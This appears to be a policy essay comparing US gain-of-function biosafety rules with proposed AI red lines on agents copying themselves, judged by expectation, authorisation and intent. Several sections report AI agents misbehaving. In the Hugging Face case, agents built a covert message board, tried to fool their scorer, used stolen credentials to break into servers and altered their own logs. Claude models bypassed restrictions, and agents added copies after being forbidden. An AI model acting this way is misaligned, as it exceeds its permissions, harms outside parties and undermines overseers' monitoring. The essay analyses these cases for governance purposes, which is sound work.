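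That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined as research that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. These are nearly the same seven as in 2012.

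With the wording "seek or achieve", that part of the definition no longer depends on what result is expected. Read literally, it covers a team that wants a more contagious virus or already has one, but it doesn't clearly cover a team that wants something else and will probably create one along the way. The "reasonably anticipated" test was meant to cover that case.

### The definition in December 2026

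The replacement was due within 120 days but took 441. The White House issued it on 20 July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which is the current policy. It prohibits federal funding for biological agent research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". It also extends the outcomes to animal and plant hosts and includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

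The third verb phrase makes the rule depend on the expected result again, but with a different threshold. Projects that only "could potentially" produce an outcome go to a review panel, which may recommend them for funding if it is satisfied that they fall short of the prohibited category. The policy defines "has the potential" using the old 2024 test of a non-trivial likelihood, but it doesn't define "substantial risk". Suppose specialists give a project a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible. That chance is non-trivial, but without a threshold for "substantial", it is unclear whether the government is barred from funding the project or can fund it after review.

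The rule isn't quite an absolute red line. The opening paragraph describes research that nobody should undertake "in any circumstance", but under a footnote to the definition, reviewers are to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures.

Most of what is needed to carry out the policy is still missing. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy gives them 180. In July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that projects NIH had flagged under the executive order would stay paused until it set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November, still told institutions to watch for guidance, and NIH doesn't seem to have issued any by early December. For now, the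 July definition and the 2025 suspension both apply.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published by ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, calls the earlier policies "complex and subjective" and the new one "a single, clear standard". That claim is hard to accept because the definition's main threshold is undefined. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the wording will cause confusion. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks it could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to an article republished by the Chinese site Huxiu. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would hold back work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function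 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The drafters deliberately replaced the list of agents with what they describe as a risk-based approach. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise describes a shift towards the potential consequences of research. Being absent from a list no longer exempts a newly discovered virus from review. However, most researchers can no longer check a list to find out quickly that the rules don't apply to them.

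### Can different people apply the test in the same way?

The limited evidence is discouraging. In 2023 GAO found that HHS had given funding agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated", which allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". HHS therefore couldn't be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended that HHS write a standard, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. A later GAO review found that HHS still hadn't written one as of December 2025.

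The definitions also caught very different numbers of projects. From 2017 to September 2022, HHS reviewed three proposals under its framework, all on influenza and all from one NIH institute. Under the 2025 executive order, NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu. Tuberculosis is an odd target for a pandemic rule, because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. The two counts aren't strictly comparable. Two of the three proposals were older projects that the 2014 pause had caught and that HHS reviewers then approved to continue, while NIH may yet clear some of the 40. Still, the change in wording seems to have mattered far more than any change in what laboratories were doing. The short deadline probably contributed too. NIH told institutions on 18 June 2025 to search their whole portfolios by 30 June, as Elliott (2025) notes.

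Outsiders can't easily check whether two committees would classify the same project alike. HHS reports the number of higher-risk projects to other federal bodies but not to the public, as GAO found. The closest thing to a public measurement is the vote on Fouchier's paper. Eighteen board members make 153 possible pairs. With a 12 to 6 vote, the number of pairs who agreed is

(12 × 11)/2 + (6 × 5)/2 = 66 + 15 = 81

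or 53% of them, which is about what coin tosses would produce. This was an unusually hard case, and the vote was on publication rather than on the definition. On Kawaoka's paper, every pair agreed.

GAO's interviews suggest that the disagreement is more about benefits than danger. Seven of the eight experts agreed that gain-of-function research of concern can pose safety and security risks, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses. Eight people is a tiny sample, but the pattern fits the Fouchier vote, where the argument was also about benefits. If the pattern holds more widely, reviewers would apply a red line more consistently if it depended only on the danger, as supporters of AI red lines say it should.

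People who agree that some research is dangerous must still agree on which research that is. For its 2026 review, GAO wrote its own definition, which covered any change to a microbe's traits that could increase the risk of human illness or death. This definition required it to include research on self-spreading vaccines to protect African wildlife from Ebola, although the auditors acknowledged that the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach humans. The advisory board's 2016 term, which covered microbes likely to cause a human pandemic, would probably not have included these experiments.

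### Review before the work starts

The procedure may be more useful for AI than the definition. Under the July 2026 policy, a project passes through several hands:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and an institutional committee analyse the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
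3. A designated official at the institution certifies the application.
4. The funding agency checks the researcher's answer. If it is considering the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
5. A single government-wide panel advises the agency, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.
6. Once the work is under way, the committee reviews it at least once a year. If the work may have become prohibited research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

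The plan in step 4 must change the experiment so that it won't produce the prohibited result. Something like this happened under the 2017 framework. HHS reviewers found one of the three influenza proposals acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH then funded a revised version that used other methods and created no enhanced pathogen. The framework's criteria included whether a less risky method would answer the same scientific question equally well.

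Step 1 is the weak point, because a researcher who wrongly answers "no" may never go before a committee. The new panel may audit a random sample of up to 25% of "no" answers each year. Even at the maximum rate, a single false "no" would have a 75% chance of not being audited, although a laboratory that gave five would have only about a 24% chance that none were audited (0.75⁵).

A second problem has been a lack of independence. Under the earlier system, funding agencies such as NIH decided which experiments got tougher scrutiny (Reason, 2025), so the organisation that wanted the research also decided whether it looked dangerous. The new panel is separate from any one agency, but it only makes recommendations.

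### What a review of agents would look like

The equivalent for AI would be a review of deployments. An operator could not deploy an agent if people who know such systems would see more than a trivial chance of it leading to a running copy that nobody can switch off. (For unreleased weights, the rule would again have to cover any copy that nobody chosen by the developer can switch off.) The operator would first assess each deployment against this rule. A committee outside the product team would review those that might break it, and a regulator could audit a sample of the rest.

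Most deployments would take minutes to review. The agent that answers questions about parcels can't reach any weights or start a server, so its operator can attest that the answer is "no". An agent that manages a company's cloud account, with a payment card and permission to create new accounts, warrants review by a committee. The committee would probably borrow the framework's question about safer methods and ask whether the agent needs to create accounts at all.

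AI reviewers would have a big advantage over biologists because they can rehearse risky work. Biologists can't find out whether an experiment will make a virus more transmissible without risking creating such a virus. An AI developer can run the same agent thousands of times in an isolated copy of its workplace and count how often each outcome occurs. Zhang and colleagues' cluster tests were roughly this kind of rehearsal, and an operator who had seen Claude Sonnet 4's results could not reasonably call an unrequested deployment unexpected.

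Clean rehearsals give only limited reassurance. If *n* independent trials produce no uncontrolled copy, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of one per trial is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 100 uncontrolled copies over 10,000 real jobs. To be confident of no more than one on average over those jobs, the developer would need about 30,000 clean trials, and the agent would have to behave in real work as it did in rehearsal. The committee should therefore judge the likelihood for the whole deployment, because a likelihood that looks trivial for one job can be close to a certainty over a year.

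The analogy also assumes that someone can make the operator comply. American biosafety policy is enforced mainly through funding: a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal money and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. The rules have little force over privately funded research, and according to the July policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation. AI companies mostly spend their own and their investors' money, so a review of agents would have to be required by law, or perhaps by the contracts of the cloud companies that rent them computers.

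### Plans that change in seconds

The comparison is weakest on timing. A grant application describes what a laboratory will do over several years, and reviewers can spend 90 days on it. An agent typically receives a goal and then works out the steps, often changing them when something fails. A committee that approved a written plan for the Palisade runs would probably not have expected some agents to download a public model instead of copying their own files.

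Asking the agent for a plan first would help a little. Many agents can write one, and an automatic checker could read it in seconds. But the checker would be judging only what the agent expects to do, and the agent may change its plan as soon as it gets an error message.

Biology experiments can also go off course, so the July policy requires researchers to evaluate their work continuously and stop when the risk rises. A scientist who sees an unexpected result can freeze the samples and call the committee the next day. But an agent that sends model weights to the wrong place has finished before anyone could read its report, so a duty to report within 24 hours would help trace the copy but not prevent it.

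A better arrangement is to make the slow judgement once and turn its conclusion into rules that can be applied quickly. The committee decides in advance what the deployment could reasonably be expected to produce, then sets limits that make the bad result unlikely. For example, the agent may start copies only on specified accounts, each copy must shut down after a day unless a person renews it, and the agent must stop if a job seems to require anything else. In Kaplow's terms, the committee applies a standard and gives the agent rules. The software around the agent can enforce most of these rules without any judgement about likelihood.

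This makes setting the limits the hard part, and they will sometimes be wrong. Agents will stop constantly if the limits are too tight, and operators will ask for wider ones, but if they are too loose, the review will have approved an escape route. A committee can revise the limits after each surprise, as "based on current understanding" implies. But a laboratory accident usually surprises one laboratory, while thousands of operators running the same model may encounter the same unexpected result on the same afternoon.

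### The helper and the outside copy

After the JARVIS incident, an operator who gives a busy agent deployment tools can reasonably anticipate that it might create a helper. The expected result is a second agent that the operator can switch off, so the deployment would pass the test. A sensible committee would also require the agent to announce any helper it creates, because an operator who doesn't know about the helper won't switch it off. The result doesn't depend on whether the agent had permission, so the deployment would pass even if the operator had ordered the agent never to create helpers, which many operators would find unsatisfactory.

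How to judge the outside copy depends on what the developer knew. If an agent can read unreleased weights and send files anywhere on the internet, and it has sent weights out even occasionally in rehearsals, the developer should never have deployed it that way. The prior review is meant to prevent this by forcing the developer to block transfers to unknown accounts before the agent starts.

Suppose instead that thousands of rehearsals passed without incident, experts thought a leak technically possible but highly unlikely, and the agent copied the weights out anyway. If the test considers only what people expected, nobody has crossed the line. The July policy avoids this problem in biology by using the word "achieves", which covers a prohibited result whether or not anyone foresaw it. A red line for agents would need the same word. Copying the weights would then be a breach in itself, and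 what the developer could have anticipated would affect only how severely the law treats it.

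## Lines drawn by what the agent was authorised to do

The limits that a review committee sets for a deployment are permissions. A red line could be based directly on such permissions and forbid any copy made without authorisation from someone entitled to give it. People would then only need to decide what an agent is allowed to do, without predicting its behaviour. Several proposals already include words such as "unauthorised" or "without human approval", but they don't define what counts as authorisation, which is the hard part.

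### Four questions

"It depends on context" is too loose to enforce, because almost any fact could count as context. For copying, four questions cover most of what matters:

- Who permitted the action, and was that person entitled to permit it?
- In which environment is the agent acting: a sealed test, a company's live service or the open internet?
- Whose credentials is it using?
- To what destination is it sending the copy?

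In the backup case, an engineer authorised to approve transfers asks an agent on the company's storage system to send the weights to the company's second data centre, using a login issued for the job. Copying the weights outside the company can start on the same system with the same login, but the permission and the destination are different.

The four answers also have to be authorised as a combination. Suppose an agent can work in two environments, holds three sets of credentials and can reach four destinations. That gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations, but the operator may have intended only three or four. If the software checks only that each password works and each destination is reachable, it will allow all 24. A useful permission therefore names a combination, such as "from live storage, with the backup login, to the second data centre, after one of five named people approves".

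A rule based on authorisation also has to cover actions the operator didn't mention. Most of these must be allowed, because no operator can list every file an agent may open. But an agent should not transfer unreleased model weights without explicit permission, because such transfers are rare and a mistake can't be undone.

### The same keystrokes, lawful or criminal

Computer-misuse law already distinguishes actions by whether they were authorised. A thief and a tester hired by a bank may type identical commands to get into the bank's network, but the tester commits no crime because the bank agreed. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorised access, which means using permitted access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

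The Supreme Court interpreted the second half of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A man secretly working with the FBI paid Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren used his patrol-car computer and his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorised access.

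The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Under its "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same applies to each area within it, such as a file or database. Van Buren was allowed into the licence-plate database, so his corrupt reason for using it didn't matter under this statute. The majority feared that the prosecutors' reading would make criminals of employees who check the news on a work computer against company policy. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, replied that ordinary property law does consider purpose, since a valet may take your car to park it but not for a joyride.

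It is still unsettled whether a written instruction can make access unauthorised. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. In Facebook's case against Power Ventures, a federal appeals court in California had held in 2016 that breaking a website's terms of use was not enough by itself, but that continuing after the company sent a letter withdrawing permission was. In Britain, the House of Lords went further in a 1999 extradition case. An American Express employee could technically open any customer's account, but her employer had assigned her only some of them. The Lords held that opening the others was unauthorised, even though no technical barrier prevented it.

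A red line that prohibited only bypassing technical barriers would work badly, because the agent could take more when the developer's security was worse. An agent that could read unreleased weights and send files anywhere could copy the weights outside the developer's systems without crossing the line.

The Court's worry about office workers also applies less to agents, because nobody is proposing to imprison them and their operators can write clear instructions. Still, if every broken instruction crossed a red line, saving a report in the wrong format would cross one, and operators who were liable for breaches would have a reason to write fewer instructions. It would be better to count a breach of written limits only when the agent copies weights, starts other agents or leaves its assigned environment.

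### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. The incident is the best real test of an authorisation line so far, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had not told them to leave the test or attack another company.

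The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each one, an agent attacks a target program through a specified flaw and retrieves a piece of secret data, called the flag, to prove it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from one another.

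Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves.

The sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, which stores software packages so that agents can install them without going online. In May, agents in training discovered that they could leave notes for each other there. They did this "without exploiting a vulnerability", using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. In late June, other agents used a flaw to gain administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, replaced it, and restarted its hacking tests two days later.

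On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task created a folder in the new package cache and put a request for help in the folder's name. This required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, Wijk and colleagues explain. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on this message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there.

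The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that OpenAI was using an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

Some of them thought Hugging Face might hold data that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential files. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers.

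Others joined quickly. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part, and the total reached about 700. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. California's reporting law didn't apply, because it excludes this kind of evaluation and covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm.

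The agents took private code and data from Hugging Face, which was exfiltration even though they were looking for information about the scorer and not model weights. Some also tampered with the records of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and all of the changes appeared to be small tests. The agents aimed to fool the scorer and often worked around automated security checks, but they seldom reasoned about deceiving people.

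### Why the agents joined

The investigators had an AI model tag the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the tags closely.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
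| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main reason for around 60% of them was to understand the scorer. These motives are narrow, and none is a wish to escape or harm Hugging Face.

The agents often noted in their reasoning that they had gone beyond their permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which is the distinction the authorisation test draws. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

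At least one agent declined to take part after judging the uploaded datasets malicious. A second refused to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent, but the agent that had found and posted the stolen credentials vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). No agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

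Agents could often tell where their authorisation ended without a precise legal definition but exceeded it anyway, so a clearer definition probably wouldn't have stopped them. It would still have given OpenAI, Hugging Face and a court the same test for what went wrong.

Clear instructions may also affect behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that attacks on out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of the earlier rate when agents ran with the instructions and software of Codex, its commercial coding product. Those instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds, but the software changed too, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the instructions.

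### Ordinary steps

Much of what the agents did looked like everyday computing. The table shows which of the four questions distinguishes each step from the routine version.

| What the agents did | Routine counterpart | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Created folders in the package cache | Installing a package, which also adds to the cache | Permission: nobody had approved messages between agents |
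| Searched public websites | Research for almost any task | Environment: the test was meant to be offline |
| Logged in to Hugging Face | The same, by the account's owner | Credentials: they belonged to other people |
| Uploaded a dataset | One of the main uses of the site | Permission: Hugging Face accepts data, not files built to expose its servers |
| Moved private files to outside storage | Backing up a project | Destination: the files' owners did not control it |

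In the attack, agents used other people's logins and exploited security flaws, which is unauthorised access on any reading of *Van Buren*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told KQED that the same attack by a foreign state would likely have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The message board is harder to classify. OpenAI had intended the agents to stay isolated, but Artifactory was not built to keep its users apart, and the agents' own login let them create folders. If only bypassing a barrier counts as a breach, the first message was not one. Yet the board allowed one agent's discovery of some passwords to become an attack by 700 agents. A line that applied only from the first break-in would not have covered the stage at which OpenAI could most easily have intervened.

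In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), law professor Kate Klonick argues that the real lesson of the breach isn't that AI went rogue, and that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. OpenAI's later report gives her some support, because it describes two problems that a ban on rogue AI would not have fixed. Many test runs had shared one login. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious scanning to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

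But blaming only the company's security ignores the fact that hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of scope. Under an authorisation line, the company has to specify what its agents may do and enforce those limits, and an agent that exceeds them is in breach even if the enforcement fails.

### Working around a restriction

Less dramatic cases are probably more common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

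Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four categories, and the gates test handles them unevenly:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. This is a breach on any reading.
- Claude reached data that a site had restricted with a token (a digital pass) or a fee. Here too it got past a barrier.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool it used for fetching web pages. The barrier was in Claude's own tool, and the page behind the link may have been open to everyone.
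- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A public form usually has no barrier at all, so only an instruction or good judgement could have ruled this out.

The link-shortening cases show that an agent can need permission from both a website's owner and the agent's operator. The owner decides who may enter the site, and the operator decides where the agent may go.

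In another set of Anthropic incidents, models attacked real systems during hacking exercises, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. They had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website, although it had permission to attack only inside a simulation.

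Whether the agent crossed the line should depend on where it actually was, because the company whose website it attacked had not agreed to the test. Other facts may bear on how much the models are to blame. The false information came from the people running the test, and Anthropic notes that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given and that some tried to end the task. But Anthropic later edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the surroundings were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still went on the offensive, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

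### Vague permissions, delegation and dangerous approvals

The obvious objection to an authorisation line is that real permissions are vague. Operators write instructions like "keep the service running", and Zhang and colleagues told the agents on their cluster to take "appropriate measures". Software permissions also tend to be broader than anyone intends. For example, a login meant for installing packages was enough to build a message board for 1,200 agents.

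Narrower permissions would help, but nobody will foresee every use of a login, which is a good reason to require express approval before an agent copies itself rather than infer approval from its access. This means more interruptions, and a person who gets fifty approval requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. Expressly approving a category in advance, such as "up to thirty copies on this cluster", avoids most of these requests.

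Delegation causes a different problem, because agents give work to other agents. A simple rule is that a delegate may use only those permissions that everyone before it in the chain also had. If *P*₁ is the set of actions that the first agent may take, *P*₂ the set for the second, and so on, then the last agent may take only the actions in

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

where ∩ means the overlap between sets. Handing work over can then shrink a permission but never enlarge it. The Gemini agent that could only plan code changes, and reportedly started a second agent to make them, would have broken this rule. Computer scientists call a related flaw the "confused deputy": a program with wide permissions misuses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

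The rule assumes that the chain starts with someone entitled to give orders, but on the message board it often didn't. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with a single self-appointed coordinating agent. One agent decided it could try some cloud credentials because nothing on the board prohibited using them.

After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically, and one reported that it had acted on a "SIGNED" authorisation. A valid signature proves which agent sent a message but not that the sender had any authority, and none of these agents had any.

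OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the improvised board. A model that has learned to accept tasks from other agents needs some way to check that a task originally came from a person or organisation entitled to assign it. Otherwise, the model could treat any agent's request as authorisation for any action.

A red line based on authorisation can't rule out every dangerous action, because a developer may authorise one. For example, a company could tell an agent to put copies of an untested model on ten thousand rented machines, with no plan for shutting them down, and every copy would be authorised.

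Part of the answer is that nobody can give permission on someone else's behalf. OpenAI was entitled to let its agents hack inside its own evaluation, but it could not have authorised the attack on Hugging Face. Copying a model should therefore require consent from both whoever is entitled to control the weights and whoever is entitled to control the machine. That protects outsiders, but a reckless company copying its own model onto machines it legitimately rents will have both consents. The law would have to limit what anyone may authorise, just as a factory owner can't authorise staff to lock the fire exits. A review before deployment, like the one for risky biological research, could set such limits.

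### One rule, different facts

An authorisation line may seem to lack the universality that the World Economic Forum group wanted, because the same copy can be fine in one building and forbidden in the next. As with theft, though, only the facts change. The rule stays the same:

*For every agent, every copy and every machine, the agent may put the copy on the machine only if those entitled to control the weights and the machine have authorised it.*

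In short, the rule is "no copy outside authorised systems". The same rule can apply in different countries, and in both tests and live services, even though each company has its own list of authorised systems. For freely downloadable models, the licence gives the first consent to everyone who follows its terms, so only the second consent is in question.

Disagreement about who is entitled to authorise copying could keep the rule from being universal. A government might order a company to hand over its model weights and treat the order as authorisation, while the company's home government considers the transfer theft. A country could also make the rule meaningless by letting operators authorise "any copy the agent finds useful". An international agreement would need a common minimum standard, such as requiring an identified person or organisation to approve the type of copy and its destination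 before copying starts.

### All six cases

| Case | Who permitted it? | Environment | Credentials | Destination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The operator, in advance | Operator's service | Issued for this job | Operator's machines | Allowed |
| Backup | The engineer, if entitled | Company storage | Issued for this job | Company's second data centre | Allowed |
| Helper | Nobody | Operator's account | Issued for other work | Operator's account | Depends on what silence means |
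| Public-weights | The operator, if it allows renting | Open internet | Operator's account | Rented server | Usually allowed |
| Outside-copy | Nobody entitled | Developer's systems | May be valid | Account outside the developer's control | Forbidden |
| Split-work | Someone, for each piece | Permitted for each piece | Valid for each piece | Permitted for each piece | Steps allowed, copy forbidden |

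Authorisation handles the scaling case better than any list of tasks or models, because it also covers the version in which the operator forbids scaling. When Zhang and colleagues forbade their agents to use cluster resources, Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding copies. The command still worked, so this counts as a breach only if the test includes written limits as well as technical barriers.

Whether the agent should make the backup depends on the engineer's authority. If only five people may approve transfers of weights and this engineer isn't one of them, the agent should refuse, however sensible the request. It should also refuse if an intruder is using the engineer's account, although it may have no way to tell.

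In the helper case, the agent uses a valid login on its operator's account and doesn't bypass any barrier. Whether it has broken a rule depends on whether silence counts as permission or refusal. A global red line probably shouldn't cover this case, since the operator controls the machine and can remove the helper. The operator's own rules should settle it, and an agent that creates a helper after being told not to would then break those rules.

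In the public-weights case, the agent needs its operator's permission to rent servers. It also needs the consent of the cloud provider, which owns the machines and consents through its terms if the agent opens the account honestly. Permission to finish a task by "any reasonable means" is a weak basis for a rental that lasts beyond the task. If the agent gives a false identity, the provider has not agreed to deal with it, and the copy is unauthorised.

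Copying the weights to an outside destination is the clearest breach, provided that written limits count as well as technical access. The agent may have had a valid login and an open connection, but nobody entitled to release the weights had approved that destination.

Any test that examines agents one at a time will miss the split-work case. One agent compresses the weights, others divide the file and move the pieces between approved folders, and another synchronises a folder with a contractor who has permission to read it. Every agent can answer all four questions correctly, and the contractor still ends up with a complete model that nobody agreed to release. The line can cover this case only if the four questions apply to the finished copy as well as to each step. The operator that ran the agents is then responsible for the breach, because each agent did only what it had permission to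 do.

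## Lines drawn by intent

An authorisation line applies regardless of the agent's motive. An agent that sends its developer's weights to a stranger's account without permission breaches it, whether the agent was trying to avoid a shutdown or to be helpful. Many people will feel that this misses the point, because they are frightened by the idea of an AI that wants to escape. A red line could include that motive by forbidding an agent to copy itself *in order to* escape human control.

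Anyone drafting such a line has to specify whose intent counts, which proposals often leave unclear. There are three candidates:

- The user's intent is what the person giving the instructions wants.
- The developer's intent covers what the company wanted the model to do and what it knew about how the model might behave.
- The agent's intent is whatever the agent itself is trying to bring about.

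The intentions of the user, the developer and the agent often differ. Suppose a competitor bribes an engineer, who then asks an agent to make a "backup" at an address that belongs to the competitor. The user intends to steal, the developer doesn't want that, and the agent is trying to make a backup. In the Hugging Face attack, no human wanted a break-in, and most of the agents were looking for information about a scorer.

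Criminal law also grades how far people meant what they did. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, has four grades:

- Purpose: the person is trying to bring about the result.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not they want it.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway.
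- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but ought to have noticed it.

With three parties and four grades, "no malicious copying" could mean any of twelve different rules.

### Weapons treaties that ban a purpose

The best-established bans based on intent are in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Both use what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, which bans having a substance only if it is for the wrong purpose.

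The biological treaty bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Under the chemical treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

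The chemical treaty has lists, called schedules, but they mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The ban itself is wider because it depends on intended use. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water companies use it everywhere, but a barrel of chlorine that an army means to drop on a town is a chemical weapon. The ban also covers substances that nobody has invented yet, so negotiators don't have to keep rewriting it as chemistry advances.

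A government can lie about its purpose much more easily than about what it has stored, which is why both treaties mention types and quantities. A laboratory testing an antidote to ricin, a plant poison, might need a few milligrams of it. If inspectors find several kilograms, they can tell without a confession that the stock isn't just for testing an antidote. The chemical treaty applies part of this reasoning through numerical thresholds. A state may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous scheduled chemicals. It must also declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical such as phosgene, a First World War gas that plastics manufacturers now use in bulk.

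An AI version could forbid operators from running copies of a model in numbers or places that their declared work does not justify. Zhang and colleagues applied the same test when they counted how often an agent created more copies than its task required. The test works fairly well for running copies because each one takes up hardware that somebody can count.

Quantity is a poor guide to intent when the material is stored model weights. One stolen copy is enough to make a thousand, so a small number of copies doesn't show that the purpose is harmless. Biologists have the same difficulty, since one vial of bacteria can seed a whole fermenter. For a single copy of the weights, intent has to be judged by where the copy is stored, and it is hard to think of a legitimate job that requires unreleased weights to be in an account their developer doesn't control.

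The criterion also depends on somebody checking compliance. The biological treaty, unlike the chemical one, has no permanent inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the biological treaty, then broke it by running a huge secret weapons programme, partly in institutes it presented as civilian.

### When supplying a tool is a crime

British law applies a purpose test to individuals who handle hacking tools. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, creates three offences that each depend on the person's state of mind.

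| What the person does | What the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|
| Makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a tool | The person intended it for use in a computer-misuse offence |
| Supplies or offers to supply a tool | The person believed it was likely to be used in such an offence |
| Obtains a tool | The person intended to use it in such an offence, or to pass it on for that use |

Section 3A covers any "article", including a program or electronic data, so model weights would presumably qualify. The intrusion-software entry in export control was an attempt to describe the dangerous tools. Section 3A depends instead on intent, so a security tester can lawfully have the same copy of Metasploit that would be illegal for someone planning a break-in.

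The hard word is "likely", which the Act doesn't define. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, tells prosecutors to consider:

- whether somebody developed the tool solely and deliberately to commit computer-misuse offences;
- whether it is on sale widely through legitimate channels;
- whether many people use it for legitimate purposes;
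- how the offender's use compares with the tool's original purpose.

Prosecutors should also consider what the tool can do and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Sending it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals looks very different from posting it openly.

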